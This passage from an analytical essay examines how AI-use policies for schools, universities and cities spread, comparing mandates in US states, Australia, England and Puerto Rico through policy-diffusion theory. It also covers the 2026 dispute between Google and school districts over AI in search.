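The federal government has promoted AI in schools since 2025 without requiring local rules on it. President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, set national priorities for AI literacy and teacher training and created a White House task force. That July, the US Department of Education told schools they could spend existing federal grants on AI if they followed existing law.

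Federal texts can still influence local rules. Florida's rule for state colleges requires an approved definition of AI literacy and suggests that the colleges consult the US Department of Labor's framework when writing their policies.

### Australia, England and Puerto Rico

Australia's education ministers agreed a national framework for generative AI in schools in October 2023, five months before Tennessee's law. Its six principles cover teaching and learning, wellbeing, transparency, fairness, accountability, and privacy and security. The framework is guidance, but a state can turn a principle into an instruction for its public schools. New South Wales and South Australia also built chatbots for their schools, so those states decided which product pupils would use as well as how they would use it.

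Australia's national framework leaves decisions about particular pieces of work to teachers, who are expected to make clear in each task how students may or may not use AI. The framework settled whether schools should engage with AI at all, a question American school boards were still debating one by one in 2026.

England's Department for Education published its first statement on generative AI in March 2023 and has updated it several times. The department lets schools make their own choices about AI within the law on data protection and child safety. In January 2025 it added safety expectations for AI products, which schools can raise with suppliers. Schools can write their own homework policies, but they must follow the exam boards' rules for coursework that counts towards national qualifications. The boards' joint council treats unacknowledged AI work as malpractice.

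Puerto Rico, which has one education department for all its public schools, went further than any of these. Playlab reports that the department's January 2026 guidance makes Microsoft Copilot the only generative AI tool that students aged 13 and over may use. Choosing one tool for all schools gives students the same access wherever they study, but it also means that a poor choice affects every school.

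### The arguments for and against

The best reason for a mandate is that many school boards were not going to decide on their own. Some district leaders were waiting for their state to act first, and a deadline forces them to decide. A mandate also puts the subject on a public agenda, where parents and teachers can object before the board votes.

Equal treatment is a stronger argument for requiring local policies than it may seem from the laws themselves. Mak cites data from a RAND-led panel in which teachers and principals in higher-poverty schools were about half as likely to have received guidance on AI. Voluntary advice probably helps the districts that have staff to read it, and few of the policies in Britten's sample cited any. Requiring every board to have a policy at least reaches the poorer districts, though a quickly copied policy won't give their teachers the training that richer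 districts can pay for.

The main objection is that districts can comply only on paper. The law firm KJK warns in *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that adopting the state model makes a district compliant but "will not, by itself, make the district safe". The firm thinks the gap between compliance and safety is widest in special education. Lawyers have an interest in telling districts they need more than a free template, but the procedures missing from the model support the firm's point. One of Mak's respondents similarly distinguished policy from "what's actually happening in the classrooms".

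Opponents of mandates also worry that statewide rules won't suit every district. The objection is weak against Ohio's law, which lets a board adopt almost any policy. It applies more to Florida, where a rural school with one teacher for a subject must offer a comparable lesson without AI, just as a large suburban school must. WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026) noted that questions remained about how districts would apply the rules. Some teachers may find it easier to drop an AI tool than to prepare two versions of a lesson.

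Requiring boards only to have a policy seems worthwhile if the state supplies a usable text and allows enough time, because the requirement places little burden on them and prompts a decision. But a board's vote alone doesn't show that the requirement has succeeded. If someone reads the answers, Tennessee's approach of asking boards how they will enforce their policies is better than Ohio's on this point.

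Florida's clauses are more likely to change what happens in a classroom, but they could also create a new inequality, because parents who work long hours or don't read the language of the notice may be the least likely to return the opt-in form. Schools will need staff to follow up on missing forms.

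## What the record shows about how AI rules spread

Policy diffusion occurs when one body's adoption of a rule makes others more likely to adopt it. If two school boards block chatbots in the same week, each unaware of the other's decision, no diffusion has occurred. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, a process, from convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike. He adds that researchers can study how policies are abandoned in the same way as how they are adopted. This matters for AI rules because the two largest American school districts relaxed their early restrictions and later imposed new ones.

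### Lessons from smoking laws

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three kinds of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of four mechanisms:

- Learning: a city adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere, much as people avoid a hot burner after seeing someone else touch it.
- Competition: a government reacts to the economic effects of its neighbours' policies. A state may cut welfare benefits, for example, for fear of attracting poor people from less generous states.
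- Imitation: a city copies another in order to look like it, whatever the results. Shipan and Volden compare this to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.
- Coercion: a government acts under pressure from another, as when American states raised their drinking ages to avoid losing federal highway money.

Larger cities were better at learning from others and relied less on imitation. The effect of imitation also faded sooner than the other effects.

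Shipan and Volden could not observe learning directly, so they measured cities' opportunity to learn by how widely other cities in the same state had already adopted a policy. They thought this was reasonable for antismoking laws because studies showed that the laws could reduce smoking and because cities rarely repealed them. They warn that it is harder to tell what cities learn from each other when evidence of success is limited. That warning applies to AI rules, because there is limited evidence that they succeed.

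The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. *Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and society, summarises the three pressures they identified. Coercive pressure comes from rules and from dependence on others, as when a university protects student records because it needs federal funding. Under mimetic pressure, an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, so technology directors who belong to the same association may write similar policies even if their districts have never been in contact.

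### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation of how the rules spread, the table compares the timing, wording and sources we would expect with what school districts, universities and cities did. The last row covers the possibility that institutions agree without influencing each other.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Sources | Fit with the AI record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After results are known | Revised to fix what failed | Evaluations and successful places | Weak, except on AI detectors and some cities' revisions |
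| Competition | Soon after a rival acts | Adjusted to attract or keep people | Rivals and neighbours | Little sign of rivalry |
| Imitation | Soon after a prominent body acts | Close copy, including parts that don't fit | Larger or better-known peers | Some cases among cities |
| Coercion | Just before a deadline | Close to the legal requirement | Laws and state models | Strong in a few states, from 2024 |
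| Professional norms | As associations release their texts | Shared clauses and terms | Associations and policy services | Strong for school districts |
| Same law and same problem | At about the same time, without contact | Same topics in different sentences | The law itself | Strong on topics, weak on shared sentences |

### Suppliers more than neighbours

Other large school districts do not seem to have quickly copied New York City, the country's largest district, when it blocked ChatGPT in January 2023. Los Angeles had blocked the site earlier, and most of the other large districts in Chalkbeat's survey that month had not blocked it.

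Imitation fits some city policies better. Olympia repeated a principle from Seattle's policy, much as Shipan and Volden would expect a smaller city to copy a prominent neighbour. But Olympia's staff may simply have thought the principle was good, and the text alone can't show their motive.

School boards mostly copied their AI rules from the associations and services they already relied on for other policies. Professional norms explain this better than imitation in Shipan and Volden's sense, because no board adopts Policy 2365 to look like Strauss Esmay, the company that wrote it. Universities show a similar pattern, since each office wrote mainly about its own work.

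Professional pressure does not always produce a policy, though. The main accrediting body for business schools asks them to bring new technologies into their courses. Yet Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, looked at 130 American research universities and found only eight whose business school had its own AI policy. All eight are famous universities, including Harvard, Columbia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The other business schools may have thought their university's policy was enough.

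Coercion explains little of how AI rules spread before 2024. New Jersey did not require a comprehensive AI policy when three of its boards adopted Policy 2365, and Montana boards were free to ignore the wording their association offered. Ohio's deadline gave boards a reason to vote, but they could write almost anything. The prospect of a state rule could even slow adoption, since some district leaders in 2024 were waiting to see what their state would do.

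There is even less evidence of competition. Few officials explained their rules by pointing to a rival district or state. Guidance from neighbouring states was no more alike than guidance from distant ones, though it should have been if neighbours were competing. Officials did worry about jobs, and Memon and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the state-level documents discussed preparing students for work, but that is a concern about the labour market rather than about rival states.

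Shipan and Volden's competition mechanism also covers cases where a government gains when others adopt the same policy, as with compatible infrastructure. The GovAI Coalition is an example, because San José gains leverage over vendors each time another city uses the same factsheet.

### Copying or a shared problem

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) gives several possible reasons why the public lists that governments keep of their AI systems look alike. Governments may have copied each other, but they may also have faced similar administrative problems, followed widely shared norms or had few words available for describing AI. Shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of copying. Memon and colleagues report that Qurrat ul Ain Rasheed attributes the common vocabulary of state guidance to diffusion. However, every state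 would probably write about "bias" and "privacy" even without diffusion.

Stanford and the University of Hong Kong appear to have decided independently to let instructors choose what AI use to allow in coursework. Stanford adopted its default rule on 16 February 2023, and the University of Hong Kong announced its own the next day. They were subject to different laws, and neither had much chance to copy the other. The solution was an obvious one because instructors at both universities already set the terms of their own assignments.

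Institutions that face the same problem don't always respond the same way. Poudyal measured disagreement among 20 Australian universities on a scale from 0, when all of them classified a case alike, to 1, when they were spread evenly over the five possible classifications. The score was 0 for a disclosed AI outline on an assignment that explicitly banned AI, but 0.801 when a student disclosed that AI had rewritten their language. The universities were in the same country and faced the same chatbots. That can explain why they agreed that students must follow an explicit ban, but it explains little about how they treated disclosed rewriting.

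The best evidence of copying is a shared detail that neither the law nor the problem required. For example, Chapel Hill's rules refer to "the County" even though Chapel Hill is a town, and Hopewell Valley's policy contains an unused instruction.

Chatbots may now be another reason the rules are similar. *Technohybridism* suggests that organisations using the same few AI models may start with similar wording. Of the 36 state-level documents, 11 disclosed some AI use in their editing. The paper also cites a 2024 study of reviews submitted to AI conferences, which estimated that reviewers used more AI-modified text close to the deadline and when they were less confident. Staff who have to write an unfamiliar policy by July might well do the same.

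Researchers could test whether districts used chatbots to write their AI policies by asking the main chatbots for a school AI policy and comparing the answers with policies that boards adopted. A match would be hard to interpret, because the chatbot may have learned the wording from TeachAI's toolkit. In that case, the district would have copied TeachAI's template through the chatbot without knowing whose text it was.

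### Whether anyone had results to learn from

Most institutions that copied a policy did so before anyone could know how well it worked. Wyoming, for example, used TeachAI's text before any school could have followed it for a full school year. The states cited most often had published early but had not shown better results.

Many studies of AI rules count clauses or sort policies into types, which can't show whether a rule changed anything. Mehreen's interviews at Iowa and the surveys of student trust come closer to showing effects, but they measured perceptions. Martingano's study at the Universities of Wisconsin compared course policies with learning and found no apparent relationship, which gives other universities little reason to copy one policy over another.

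New York City's review of its restrictions, due in April 2027, may provide better evidence. Fewer than half of the 36 state guidance documents that Memon and colleagues studied commit to a review cycle, and only 28 per cent include a version history. Many also lack practical advice on evaluating an AI tool after a school has introduced it.

Decisions about AI detectors offer clearer examples of institutions learning from results. Vanderbilt published the calculation behind its decision to disable Turnitin's detector, and another university could repeat it with its own numbers. TeachAI's sample policy also rejected detectors, so a district such as Monroe could benefit from that judgement without studying the evidence itself. Copying a template can therefore spread lessons from results, but only if the template's writers had learned them.

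Cities also learned from their own experience, as when San José and Boston revised their first rules, though neither city published a controlled comparison.

Shipan and Volden count political lessons as learning too. A superintendent who saw how much publicity New York's block attracted might have decided against a similar block without knowing how it affected pupils. Officials can learn such lessons long before they see test results, and the lessons may lead them to choose uncontroversial policies over effective ones.

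### Local experiments and national networks

In *Realizing the Potential of AI Localism*, a 2020 Project Syndicate essay published several years before these rules, Verhulst and Sloane argued that cities were filling a gap left by national AI strategies, which mostly sought a competitive advantage. They called this "AI localism". They wrote that local governments can act quickly and understand local conditions, and that other places can learn from what they try. They named New York, Toronto, Dubai and Yokohama among the cities serving as "laboratories".

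Verhulst and Sloane also warned that a company or interest group can gain too much influence over a small local network, and that many separate policies can become incompatible. They wanted governments to coordinate and share what they learned instead of leaving every decision to a central authority. The GovAI Coalition is close to what they had in mind.

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis compared states to laboratories, praising American federalism for letting one state "try novel social and economic experiments" without risk to the rest of the country. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, object that state governments lack the resources and incentives to invent many policies. A state that develops a policy bears the cost, while others can copy it for almost nothing. They argue that it is mostly national networks of interest groups, activists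 and funders that create new policies and persuade officials to adopt them.

Memon and colleagues think state AI guidance supports that argument. They describe the states as "interdependent" rather than as independent laboratories, and say that many have informally outsourced the production of knowledge to nonprofits. But they also found that, of the 22 documents that credited contributors, 21 cited a nonprofit and only seven listed one as a contributor. State and school employees seem to have done most of the writing, with outside organisations supplying ideas and, in a few states, long passages of text.

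Tyler and Gerken's account fits small school districts well, since many took their policies from a national nonprofit, a school boards' association or a commercial service. It fits less well where an institution had the staff to develop its own approach, as Seattle, San José and the University of Sydney did. Local governments can also create national networks themselves, since the GovAI Coalition began with city employees.

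By 2026 the networks were competing, with templates such as TeachAI's on one side and Fairplay's moratorium on the other. This probably fits Tyler and Gerken's account. The competition gives boards more choice than they had in 2023, but they aren't policy laboratories unless somebody compares the results.

Local rules can also influence states. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, a separate study of antismoking policy, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether local laws build momentum for a state law or relieve the pressure for one. According to the Ford School's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, local policies did lead to state action where legislatures were professional and health advocates had strong networks.

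It is still unclear why state legislators mandate AI rules. An Ohio senator defended that state's mandate by saying it was time for schools to decide how they would use AI. This suggests that legislators acted more because local policies were lacking than because existing ones had succeeded.

### Power over the companies

Most local AI rules tell students, teachers or employees how to use a product that a company has already built, and don't determine how the company trains or tests it. In Verhulst and Sloane's examples from 2020, local groups had more influence. In Toronto, a coalition got Sidewalk Labs, an initiative of Google's parent company, to accept six guidelines on responsible AI for its project in the city. In Brooklyn, tenants stopped a plan to replace their keys with facial recognition. Both projects were tied to a particular place, where residents could obstruct them, whereas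 a chatbot company doesn't need a town's permission to offer its website there.

Local bodies have more influence as customers, through their contracts and lists of approved tools. This influence is limited if a city or school district already depends on the company selling the tool for something else.

Google's dispute with American schools in 2026 shows the extent and limits of that influence. In August the company switched on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who used Google Classroom. New York and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums within weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Google will cut off search access for students* that Google partly reversed its decision on 3 November. It would leave Gemini and its other school tools off until an administrator turned them on. But because search now includes AI, a school that refused all AI would lose Google Search too.

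Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI". Google defended the change as giving schools more control over their tools. Shipan and Volden's study of governments does not cover coercion by a supplier, but DiMaggio and Powell's account does, because it includes dependence on another organisation.

*How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reported that Kelly Gonez of the Los Angeles school board told a meeting on 13 November that Google was trying to "hold school districts hostage". By the following Monday, AI summaries were gone from Google searches on the district's devices. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026) reported that Los Angeles had probably used another company's software to remove them, and that Fairfax County, Virginia,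 had built its own plug-in. Some districts were considering other search engines, and TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) described Chicago's schools as willing to give up Google Search.

The districts had some success. Google changed a default for schools across the country, though parents and child development experts had also pressured it. But a filter only hides the feature on one district's devices, and Google could make it useless by redesigning its search page. Even Los Angeles, the second-largest American district, is a small part of Google's market, with about half a million students compared with the 150 million students and teachers who use Google Classroom worldwide.

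Rules that bind the companies directly have come mainly from legislatures. COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, applies to a company whether or not a school has an AI policy. Memon and colleagues found that many states have also passed laws on companion chatbots for minors, but that state school guidance often didn't mention them. Five of the eight states whose guidance did discuss the harms of these chatbots had passed no law on them. A state education department can warn schools sooner than a legislature can pass a law, but its warning doesn't require the company to change the product.

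Florida's school rule falls between the two because it restricts what companies do with student data but relies on districts to refuse tools that don't comply.

The history of local AI policies is a limited guide to how rules for AI developers might spread. A school board can adopt a template in a month because it already has authority over its pupils and staff, but a rule requiring a company to test its models needs a government with power over that company. The company also has more reason to oppose such a rule than most school boards' employees had to oppose an AI policy.

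### Whose rules the studies count

Many studies of AI rules start with published policies, so they leave out institutions that published nothing. That makes it hard to measure how rules spread, because researchers also need to know which institutions could have adopted a policy and didn't. Shipan and Volden could follow all 675 cities over 25 years. George Mason University's count of 50 Virginia districts is closer to that method than a search for policies alone, because it included districts without a policy.

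Memon and colleagues also used only the latest version of each state's guidance. Oregon first published its guidance in August 2023, but the version in their collection dates from June 2026. If Oregon's current text shares a sentence with another state's, Oregon may have written it first or added it years later. Finding out would require old versions of the documents.

Large and well-known institutions receive too much attention. The 130 policies that Manikonda and Outlaw studied all come from research universities, so their results are weak evidence about community colleges. They found that 95 per cent of the policies used more weak words, such as "may" and "can", than strong ones, such as "must" and "prohibited". This fits the general preference for guidance, but the method is flawed because a ban such as "Students may not use AI" contains the weak word "may".

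Most of the record is also in English. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (2025) is a useful exception because it compares leading universities in the United States, Japan and China, but it still focuses on prominent institutions. Small colleges and schools that work in other languages are less likely to have copied an American template, so studying them would better test whether a shared problem is enough to produce similar rules.
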